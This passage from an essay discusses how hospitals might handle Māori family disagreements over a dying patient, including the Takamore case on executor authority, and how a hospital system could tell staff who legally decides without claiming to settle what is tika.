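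The principles are more useful for deciding how to wait. Both of Ngārimu's hapū would expect hospital staff to take the precautions they take when they cannot reach a family, and to give his children a chance to speak. Staff could do both without taking a side. They could also get both sides to agree that going home to sleep does not count as giving way, which might have prevented the misunderstanding between Clarke and the Kutarere family.

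If people can't agree in time, somebody must decide. The majority in *Takamore* let the executor decide because families need a prompt answer and will often accept the executor's decision without going to court. But making the executor the default decision-maker gives one side an advantage, because an executor who expects to prevail has less reason to compromise. Nin Tomas wanted the default to favour the wider family in cases like Takamore's, which would have given them the advantage instead.

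A developer should not make this choice quietly in a system's settings. A hospital could ask patients, while they are well enough, whom they trust to make decisions if their relatives disagree, and encourage them to tell those relatives. If a patient has not named anyone and the family cannot agree, the system should tell staff who has the legal authority to decide, and make clear that this comes from the common law and does not settle what is tika.
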